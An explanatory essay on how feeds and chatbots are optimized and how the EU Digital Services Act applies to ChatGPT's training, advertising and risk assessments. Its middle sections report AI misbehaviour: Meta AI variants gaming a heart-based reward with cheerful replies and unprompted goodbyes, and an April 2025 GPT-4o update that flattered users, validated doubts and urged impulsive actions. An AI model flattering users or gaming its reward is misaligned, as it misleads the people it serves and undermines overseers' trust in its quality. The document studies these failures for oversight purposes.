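# What Audits of Recommender Systems Imply for the Oversight of Chatbots

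## How feeds and chatbots are optimized

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X use one to fill the feed that appears when a person opens the app. A chatbot is a conversational assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Companies improve feeds and chatbots in much the same way, by choosing something they can measure and changing the system until the measurement goes up.

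Researchers and regulators have developed several methods for finding out what feeds do, including company reports, paid audits, scripted accounts, experiments and access to internal data. In 2023, the European Union made several of these methods compulsory for the largest platforms under its Digital Services Act (DSA), and in August 2026 it brought ChatGPT under the same law. Whether the methods also work for chatbots depends a good deal on how each kind of system acquires its goals.

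An optimization target is the measured quantity that engineers train, tune or select a system to increase. It may differ from the system's stated purpose. For example, the owner of a video service may want to inform people while its engineers tune the service for minutes watched. Many targets are forms of engagement, meaning measured use, such as clicks, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. Overseers care about the target because optimizing for it has side effects. A feed tuned for replies will favour any post that draws them, including posts that draw angry replies, even if nobody at the company intended this.

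### The scoring rule of a feed

The clearest public example is Twitter, now X, which released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. In a post explaining the release, Twitter described how it assembled a timeline. Software first retrieved about 1,500 candidate posts, on average half of them from accounts the user followed. For each candidate, a neural network then estimated the probability that the user would engage with it in each of ten ways, such as liking it or replying to it. Twitter combined these probabilities into a score, ranked the posts by score, and adjusted the result with a final round of filters. It ran this process about five billion times a day.

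The step from probabilities to score is simple arithmetic, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Multiply the probability of each action by a fixed weight for that action, and add up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on for the other actions.

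Twitter's recommendation algorithm weights each action by how much the company wants it. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduced the weights from Twitter's public repository: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet, 12.0 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, gives the same figures for likes and replies.

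| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.2% | 0.027 |
| Score | | | 0.185 | | 0.127 |

Post B is twice as likely to earn a like, yet post A ranks higher because a reply counts 27 times as much. Post B would need a 31.6% chance of a like to draw level. It would overtake post A if the company cut the weight of a reply below 6.25 and changed nothing else. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites figures from the same release showing that a reply the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. A 1% chance of such an exchange therefore added more to a post's score than a like that was certain to happen.

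An outsider can learn a fair amount from a list like this. Narayanan noticed that it gave no weight to pausing over a post while scrolling, and he approved, since people pause over many posts they would never endorse. Negative feedback, such as marking a post as uninteresting, carried a high weight, so users could partly correct their own feeds.

The list also has limits. Twitter stored it separately from the code because engineers adjust such weights often, and had already changed it once by the time Narayanan wrote. Scores also don't translate directly into reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay against assuming that their reach grew by the same factor, since reach depends on how users react and how the system reacts to them in turn. The formula also doesn't show why the number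 is 13.5. Someone at the company chose it, perhaps because replies bring people back or make for better conversation. Still, one short table contained a large part of the feed's target, so anyone who disliked the target could point to the number they would change.

### Where a chatbot's target comes from

A chatbot writes its reply piece by piece rather than sorting existing posts. Each piece depends on the conversation so far and on billions of internal numbers set during training. After its first training on text, the model can continue a passage but has no consistent way of answering people. The next stage, post-training, gives it one and sets most of the target the chatbot is optimized for.

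OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained ChatGPT at the time. Engineers first trained the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts, a set of reward signals rated the answers, and updates made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. According to OpenAI, the signals reflected whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they fitted the Model Spec, its published principles for model behavior. OpenAI weighted the signals, as Twitter weighted the actions in its formula, but did not give the weights.

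People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so companies train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and the formula

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

turns the difference into a prediction. Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of one gives about 73% and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that the raters made.

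The instructions given to raters, rather than this formula, define "better". Two teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have used the method for different purposes. For the general assistant Meta AI, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one reward model on annotators' judgements of helpfulness. For AI characters in social chat, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were. An outsider could not distinguish the two uses from the equations alone.

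Users' own reactions can also serve as a reward. Meta AI's users can leave a heart on a reply, and about one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the same chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then released all three in an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, most of all in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

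The replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye unprompted, sometimes on every turn, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart in the training data. Engineers call this reward hacking, where a system raises its score without improving the quality the score was supposed to track.

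The weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 resemble those in Twitter's table but are much harder to interpret. Twitter's weights multiply the chance of a definite act, such as a reply. These weights apply to scores from other neural networks, which learned their standards from thousands of past human judgements, and each network scored answers to its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training target partly because they were correlated with retention. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. A company that disclosed only that it trained its chatbot to earn hearts would be telling the truth, but an overseer would also want to know that it chose hearts partly for their link to retention.

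Training produces several candidate models, and the company then chooses which one to release. That choice can introduce a target that appears in no reward signal. Suppose a company trains ten candidates only for accuracy and releases the one that brings the most users back the next day. Over many releases, this rule selects for models that increase return visits.

Nie and colleagues describe a process that declared engagement as its aim at both stages. For each update, they gave the new model to about 10% of users and the old one to another 10%, then compared the groups for a week on two measures. "Breadth" was the average share of measured periods in which a user engaged at all, and "depth" was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4%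 in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but the A/B test showed that depth among real users fell by 2.9%. A reward model only estimates what the company wants, and the team had trained the chatbot to give answers that this one could no longer score reliably. The team then adopted a rule of thumb that such win rates should stay below 65%.

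System prompts and memory also influence a chatbot's answers after training. A system prompt is the instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it alters the chatbot's behaviour immediately. Memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, so two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers.

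A chatbot's target is set jointly by rating instructions, reward models, the relative weights of those models, release tests, a system prompt and the judgement of whoever approves the launch. These include numbers, prose and decisions made in meetings, so no single formula contains them all.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI, which the company described in unusual detail, shows how the parts interact. GPT-4o had been the model behind ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The company began to roll out another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

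OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that in adjusting the default personality, the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A fuller account, dated 2 May, said the update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor the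 results for each change, so outsiders cannot determine how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence on the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without live users, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

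OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI does not dwell on a further weakness in the evidence. The A/B test counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the training. A model rewarded for pleasing users in the moment can be expected to do well on a test of whether it pleases them, so the test was a poor check on the training signal.

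By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

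The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, citing the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. OpenAI's own account refers more vaguely to "positive signals" from users. The two versions are compatible, since OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but they would lead an overseer to different conclusions about what ChatGPT was being optimized for. To settle that question, an overseer would need to see the test results and the launch discussion.

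User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before that April. A Wall Street Journal passage, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes ChatGPT showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI training on their choices. OpenAI staff called this "local user preference optimization". Many users liked the result. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among people who found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate.

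### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

In August 2025, three months after the rollback, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company played down time spent and clicks as measures of success and said it cared more about whether users "leave the product having done what [they] came for". It said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

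In January 2026, OpenAI made a more categorical promise in its principles for advertising in ChatGPT, which CIPPIC quotes: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI added that it ranks user trust and user experience above revenue. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the pledge on time spent the hardest of the advertising pledges to keep, and CIPPIC offered the cynical reading that the company would optimize for retention instead.

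The doubters have a point about the wording, because time spent is one form of engagement and return visits are another. A company could keep every chatbot session short and still shape the chatbot's manner by testing which version brings people back. Return visits are also ambiguous evidence, since people come back both to a tool that solved their problem and to a companion that flatters them. OpenAI still wants to use behavioural data. In a December 2025 memo to staff, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals". None of this shows that OpenAI has broken its promise, but to test that promise an overseer would need to know which signals the company includes in the rewards and which metrics it uses to decide on a launch. The public statements give neither.

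### Differences that matter for oversight

A feed selects from posts that already exist, so an auditor can in principle compare the posts the system showed with those it passed over, or with a simple alternative such as newest first. An alternative used for comparison in this way is called a baseline. Generated text has no obvious baseline. Answers to "Should I leave my job?" have no chronological order, and the model could have written billions of different replies. Meta's team compared each chatbot with the version before it, which shows whether engagement rose but not whether the earlier version was already too eager to please. Before calling an answer sycophantic, an auditor must decide what an honest answer would have been.

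Many people may see the same post in a feed, and researchers can collect it, count its views and ask who else received it. A chatbot writes its reply for one person, and usually nobody else reads it. An outsider who types the same question into a new account gets an answer that doesn't draw on that person's history or memory. Conversations about relationships and companionship are the most private, and optimization may matter most there, since the heart-trained versions of Meta AI gained most in those conversations.

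Feeds and chatbots also differ in when the optimization happens. Twitter applied its weights every time someone opened the app. An engineer could change one number and reorder the next timeline, and could in principle log the probabilities, weights and final score for any post. A reward model is used during post-training. By the time a user asks a question, its influence is already built into the chatbot's parameters, and the system need not score the reply. Learning what a particular reward did may mean training the model again without it, as Han and colleagues did for their comparison; each run used 256 high-end processors for one to two days. Records from months earlier, such as rating instructions, reward weights and release test results, may be better evidence. System prompts are the exception, because they apply while the chatbot is in use and a company can change them overnight.

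This contrast is weakening because feeds are starting to use language models. Bekavac and Mayer found that X now uses its own model, Grok, in moderating, labelling and ranking posts, and that the public code omits the model's prompts and weights. Some of the obstacles to inspecting chatbots now apply to feeds too.

Finally, a conversation builds on itself. Today's clicks on a feed shape tomorrow's posts, but in a chat, every reply and the user's response to it become part of the input to the next reply. A slightly flattering answer can draw a more confident message from the user, which the model then has to contradict or go along with. Training does not always take this into account. Nie and colleagues optimized only the last reply in a conversation whose earlier part was fixed, then measured the results over a week of real use. Any drift over twenty turns would have affected their engagement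 figures, even though no reward signal had scored it. An auditor who sends a chatbot one question at a time would also miss this drift, because each answer may look acceptable on its own even if the conversation becomes harmful after an hour.

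## What the Digital Services Act requires, and which parts of a chatbot it covers

The DSA reserves its strictest duties for very large platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These duties concern systemic risk, which the law explains with a list instead of a definition. The list covers four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to human rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026).

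The list of risks does not include optimization targets, so a company has to discuss what it tunes a system to increase only if the tuning contributes to one of the listed risks. Who can read that discussion also matters, because some duties produce evidence for the public and others only for regulators.

### From risk assessment to data access

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) first requires the company to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems" (Article 34). It must do this by the day the duties start to apply, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The assessment must consider how recommender systems, advertising systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system" influence those risks. A reward model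 seems to qualify, so the Commission could reasonably expect a chatbot company to discuss its reward signals. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) thinks the duty to assess new functions may matter more for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies change their models often. But the wording of the duty is open to dispute. In the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, each change had looked beneficial on its own. A company could claim in good faith that such an update adds no new function, or that nobody expected it to have a critical impact.

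Article 35 requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The company chooses among measures such as changing a service's design, testing and adapting algorithms, and improving internal tests and documentation. The article does not require OpenAI, for example, to lower the weight of a thumbs-up signal and measure sycophancy before and after, although the comparison would be good evidence of the signal's effect.

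Article 37 requires the company to pay an outside firm once a year to check whether it has complied. The firm must have no conflict of interest. It may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and it may audit the company for at most ten years running. The company must give the auditor all relevant data and answer its questions. The auditor then issues an opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the company has a month to respond to any recommendations. Because the audit concerns compliance, the auditor need not work out what a system optimizes for unless one of the duties depends on the answer.

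Articles 38 and 39 give users and the public access to evidence. Under Article 38, a company that uses recommender systems must offer at least one version of each that does not rely on profiling, so anyone can compare results with and without it. Article 39 requires a searchable public repository of advertisements. Each entry must show the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached, and must stay up for a year after the advertisement was last shown.

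Article 40 gives regulators and researchers the most access to a company's internal information. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of the company's algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA.

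### The designation of ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, and counts 28 designated services in all. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI itself had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Both figures count only people who used the search features.

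OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Under the law, a company has four months to comply after the Commission notifies it. Counted from 31 August, that period ends at the turn of the year.

OpenAI did not contest its designation, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). Other companies have contested theirs, including Amazon. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), it asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation or, failing that, to free it from duties such as offering a non-profiling option. The court dismissed the case.

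### Whether a written answer is a search result

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering queries, and that returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

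Supporters of this view rely on the words "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that they cover a written answer as well as a list of links, and that the Commission had already put substance above form in its December 2025 decision to fine X. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, find further support in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. One of its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, describes a chatbot that searches all websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and produces a single output. They also point out that Google now places generated summaries above its links. If a written answer did not count as search, the rules would cover this activity at Google but not at OpenAI.

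Joan Barata, a legal scholar at Católica University in Porto, made the opposing case in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). Barata distinguished tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers, even when those answers begin with a search. On this view, only some of ChatGPT's features are search, and applying the term more widely would leave it with little meaning. Barata also doubted that ChatGPT is an intermediary. The DSA recognizes three kinds of intermediary service, which transmit, temporarily store or host information that users provide, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text.

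That last objection would also exclude Google Search, which does not fit neatly into the three categories either, as Lorente and Gardhouse show, yet the law plainly covers search engines. Barata's first point is stronger, particularly for answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse would include those answers too, because a model that stores facts in its parameters and retrieves them on request works much like an index. But the recital they rely on describes a chatbot that searches websites, which a model answering from its training alone does not do. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to people who have seen "information indexed and presented" on its interface, and a model's parameters are only analogous to an index.

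### Whether the designation reaches the chat function

The designation's scope determines what OpenAI must assess. Drawing on a Politico report, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the DSA, has warned that emotional dependency and addictive design could fall outside it.

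The narrow reading has some legal support. Under recital 15, when the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its provisions apply only to those services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging. The Commission based ChatGPT's designation on OpenAI's user figures, which exclude people who only chat.

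Vermeulen and Lemoine nonetheless see a case for the wider reading. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 extends the assessment to a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. In October 2025, according to Jahangir, a Commission spokesperson said that a large language model could come under the DSA if a company integrated it into a designated service. Since then ChatGPT has continued to run searches automatically, often in the middle of a conversation. Once it has fetched a list of candidates, that list remains part of the input when the user asks which one to support, so it would be odd to call the first answer search and treat the second as unrelated.

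This argument is stronger because ChatGPT uses the same post-trained parameters whether or not it searches the web. Training that rewards pleasing users can make its news summaries as flattering as its advice about a marriage. OpenAI therefore cannot properly assess how training affects search answers without examining the training that also shapes ChatGPT's conversations.

It could still confine the assessment to harms that arise in search answers, which would be the most serious drawback of the narrow reading. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, which would leave more than half outside the assessment. Conversations about loneliness or relationships, where optimization may matter most, seldom need a web search, so an assessment could comply with the narrow reading without covering them.

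### Duties that stop at online platforms

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that hosts information from its users and spreads it to the public at their request. Several duties apply only to platforms. These duties are in an earlier part of the law, outside the section on very large services, and may not apply to ChatGPT because of how the Commission classified it.

| Article | Duty | Does it bind a very large search engine? |
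|---|---|---|
| 25 | Do not deceive or manipulate users through interface design | No |
| 26 | Label advertisements; do not target them by profiling with sensitive data | No |
| 27 | Publish the main parameters of recommender systems | No |
| 28 | Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | No |
| 34, 35 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit | Yes |
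| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | Yes, but the definition of "recommender system" mentions only platforms |
| 39 | Publish an advertisement repository | Yes, but the definition of "advertisement" mentions only platforms |
| 40 | Give regulators and vetted researchers access to data | Yes |

The oddities in Articles 38 and 39 look like drafting slips. In a September 2022 text from the Council of the European Union (2022), Article 38 still applied only to platforms. The adopted version also names search engines, as does the European Parliament's summary of the law, but legislators did not widen the definition to match. A company could try to exploit the mismatch, but it would have to explain why legislators named search engines in articles that could never apply to them.

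Article 27 comes closer than any other article to making a company publish its optimization target. It requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions which criteria are most significant in determining what it suggests to users, and the reasons for their relative importance. For Twitter's formula, a full answer might say that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like and explain why. Search engines have no equivalent duty.

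Extending Article 27 to ChatGPT would close only part of the gap. OpenAI could correctly answer that it selects sources by relevance, freshness and reliability, but those criteria apply only to choosing information when a user asks a question. The reward signals used in post-training shaped the model months earlier, and a return rate used to decide which model to launch was never a parameter of the model. A duty to disclose a chatbot's target would have to expressly name training rewards and launch criteria.

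Article 40 gives regulators a better route, because it requires a company to explain its systems to them, including their "testing". The Commission could ask OpenAI which metrics it used to decide on a launch, including the one in April 2025. The public might never see the answer, because the Commission must protect trade secrets.

Article 25 covers platforms but not search engines, so a regulator can order a platform to stop using a manipulative design. A search engine company instead considers the same design in its risk assessment, as a possible harm to well-being, and proposes a proportionate response. The company also addresses risks to minors through this assessment, and Article 35 mentions age checks and parental controls among possible measures. Other EU laws still apply, including consumer law and the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

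Part of ChatGPT might still count as a platform. Users can build custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and publish them for others. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this meets the definition. If so, Articles 25 to 28 would apply to that part even without 45 million users. Article 27 would then make OpenAI explain how it ranks custom GPTs in its directory, though this would reveal little about how it trained the underlying model. Stan argues that calling the whole of ChatGPT a platform would have had a different drawback, because it would have treated the model's output as other people's content, for which platforms are protected from liability.

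### Profiling inside a conversation

A feed can offer the non-profiling option that Article 38 requires by sorting posts by date or general popularity and ignoring what the company knows about the user. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as health, interests, behaviour or location. Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks ChatGPT's memory of past sessions should count as profiling. A user who switches memory off and opens a temporary chat might then have the required option.

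But people also reveal a great deal within one session. Suppose a user mentions a diabetes diagnosis and ten messages later asks for a lunch idea. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use the diagnosis and will probably suggest something low in sugar. If it used only the last message, it would miss the diagnosis and might give worse advice, and it couldn't interpret a follow-up such as "anything cheaper?". A strict ban on using personal details would stop the chatbot from holding a conversation.

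It might be more workable to distinguish facts that users state from traits that the system infers. Using a stated diagnosis to answer a question about food is close to what the user asked for, while guessing from someone's tone that they are depressed, and choosing sources accordingly, looks much more like evaluating them. This distinction is technically difficult to apply to a chatbot. A feed usually has a stored profile that engineers can disconnect, but a language model processes the whole conversation at once, and no separate component holds the guess about depression. OpenAI could instead apply the rule only to retrieval, by choosing web sources from the latest question, stripped of personal details, and letting the model use the full conversation to write its answer. That would fit the article's focus on how a system selects and orders information, though Olaizola Rosenblat notes that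 a blended answer makes the order and prominence of information hard to identify.

Auditors can also use the non-profiling option as a baseline. They could ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without memory to see what memory changes, including sycophancy, which OpenAI believed memory had worsened in some cases. The comparison would not measure the effect of post-training, because both versions run on the same parameters. If post-training had made the model sycophantic, it could flatter users with or without memory, and the comparison might find no difference.

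### Advertisements and context hints

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, users on the free and cheapest paid plans see "sponsored" cards beneath the answers, matched to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations, topics or keywords for which their product may be relevant. A maker of sleeping aids might supply "trouble sleeping". Slaughter and May report that OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that the Commission has received questions about the advertisements' transparency and targeting.

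Article 39 requires the repository to show whether the advertiser meant to reach "one or more particular groups of recipients" and, if so, the main parameters used. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the hints published as such parameters, so that the public can see whether a company asked for its ads to appear when people describe symptoms or family trouble. OpenAI might reply that a hint describes a conversation rather than a group of people.

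The wording gives the reply some support, but the distinction it makes is slight. People who tell a chatbot that they cannot sleep are a group with something in common, and the advertiser chose the hint to reach them. Publishing the hint would not compromise their privacy, because the words "trouble sleeping" identify nobody. The case for publication is also stronger because Article 26, which forbids platforms to target advertisements using profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions, may not apply to ChatGPT.

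Olaizola Rosenblat asks the Commission to settle the matter in guidelines. Article 39 allows guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of repositories. OpenAI could object that defining what counts as a targeting parameter goes beyond those subjects, and a court might then have to decide.

If the hints were published, overseers could see which kinds of conversation bring in money and test whether ChatGPT steers people toward them or prolongs them. The hints alone couldn't establish that OpenAI had trained it to do either.

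### When the public might read the first assessment

The first round of designations suggests that public reports will take a long time to appear. The Commission designated 19 services on 25 April 2023. Their duties began at the end of that August, and their first risk assessments were due immediately, but most of the public reports appeared only in late November 2024. The first audits took about a year, and Article 42 gives a company up to three months after it receives the audit report to publish its risk assessment.

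On the same timetable, OpenAI would complete its first assessment by January 2027, receive its first audit report around January 2028 and publish both by about April 2028. These dates are inferred from the earlier round, and OpenAI is free to publish sooner. The Commission should receive the assessment soon after OpenAI completes it, but everyone else may have to wait 15 months to read it. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT and went through at least six updates in its first year, so the model described in the assessment could well be withdrawn or much altered by the time the public reads about it.

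### How the AI Act's duties differ

OpenAI already has duties under the AI Act, which applies to the model and not to the service around it. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them. If a model may pose systemic risks, they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

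The DSA and the AI Act use different tests for systemic risk. The DSA's test is the number of users. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes it when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Less advanced models can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination, they argue, and a computing threshold may miss a smaller system on which many institutions depend. Their point applies to companion chatbots, which can hold a user's attention for hours without running on the most advanced models.

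A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The code expressly mentions influence over many turns of conversation, which single-question tests miss. But a chatbot that flatters users because they reward it with hearts doesn't fit the definition well, since it may do so without anyone having planned to change users' beliefs. The DSA's reference to serious harm to mental well-being fits better, if the designation covers the chat function.

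Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that the DSA also gives researchers a right to data, which the AI Act does not. Under a recital of the AI Act meant to limit duplication, a company is presumed to have met the Act's risk duties for a model inside a designated search engine if the DSA's risk rules already cover the model. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A company that took the narrow view of its designation would therefore have trouble relying on its DSA assessment for the risks of conversation.

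The AI Act addresses the optimization target more directly than the DSA does. Its Annex XI requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to describe "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The company must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, on request, but need not publish it. For Meta AI, an honest entry would presumably have listed helpfulness, safety and, in two of the three test versions, hearts. The annex is less clear about choices made after training. A company that trained its model for accuracy but chose which version to release by how often users returned could list only accuracy.

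## Companies' own risk assessments

The largest platforms have written yearly risk assessments since 2023, and OpenAI must complete its first for ChatGPT by January 2027. The DSA lists the risks to cover but does not prescribe a method. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the law does not say which rights a company should examine first or which indicators would count as evidence of harm. Companies nevertheless use much the same procedure. They estimate how bad a risk would be without safeguards, then decide how much of it their safeguards remove.

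### From inherent to residual risk

X's reports set out the steps fairly clearly. For its first report, which described the service as it was around 31 July 2023, X divided the DSA's four groups of risks into 15 areas. In each area, it assessed the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, by considering how the platform's design, functioning, use or misuse could contribute to harm. X then matched its existing controls to that risk and judged how much remained, which it calls the residual risk. The third report (X, 2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. It builds on the earlier two and adds further steps X could take against the residual risk.

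The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation in The Hague, describes X's risk-rating rules in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). X treats inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity". It puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low or negligible ones in Tier 3, but does not disclose the thresholds.

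Suppose a company scores a risk's probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A risk with a probability of 4 and a severity of 5 scores 20. If the company believes its controls remove 90% of the risk, 2 points remain and the risk might fall into the lowest tier. If it believes they remove half, 10 points remain and the same risk might fall into the middle tier. The two results differ only because of the company's opinion of its own controls, so checking the rating requires evidence of how well those controls work.

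The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X, in one of its reports, called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but considered the risk managed and classed the spread of such material as low risk. X can hardly have thought the harm mild, so it must have rated the risk low because it was confident that such material would rarely spread.

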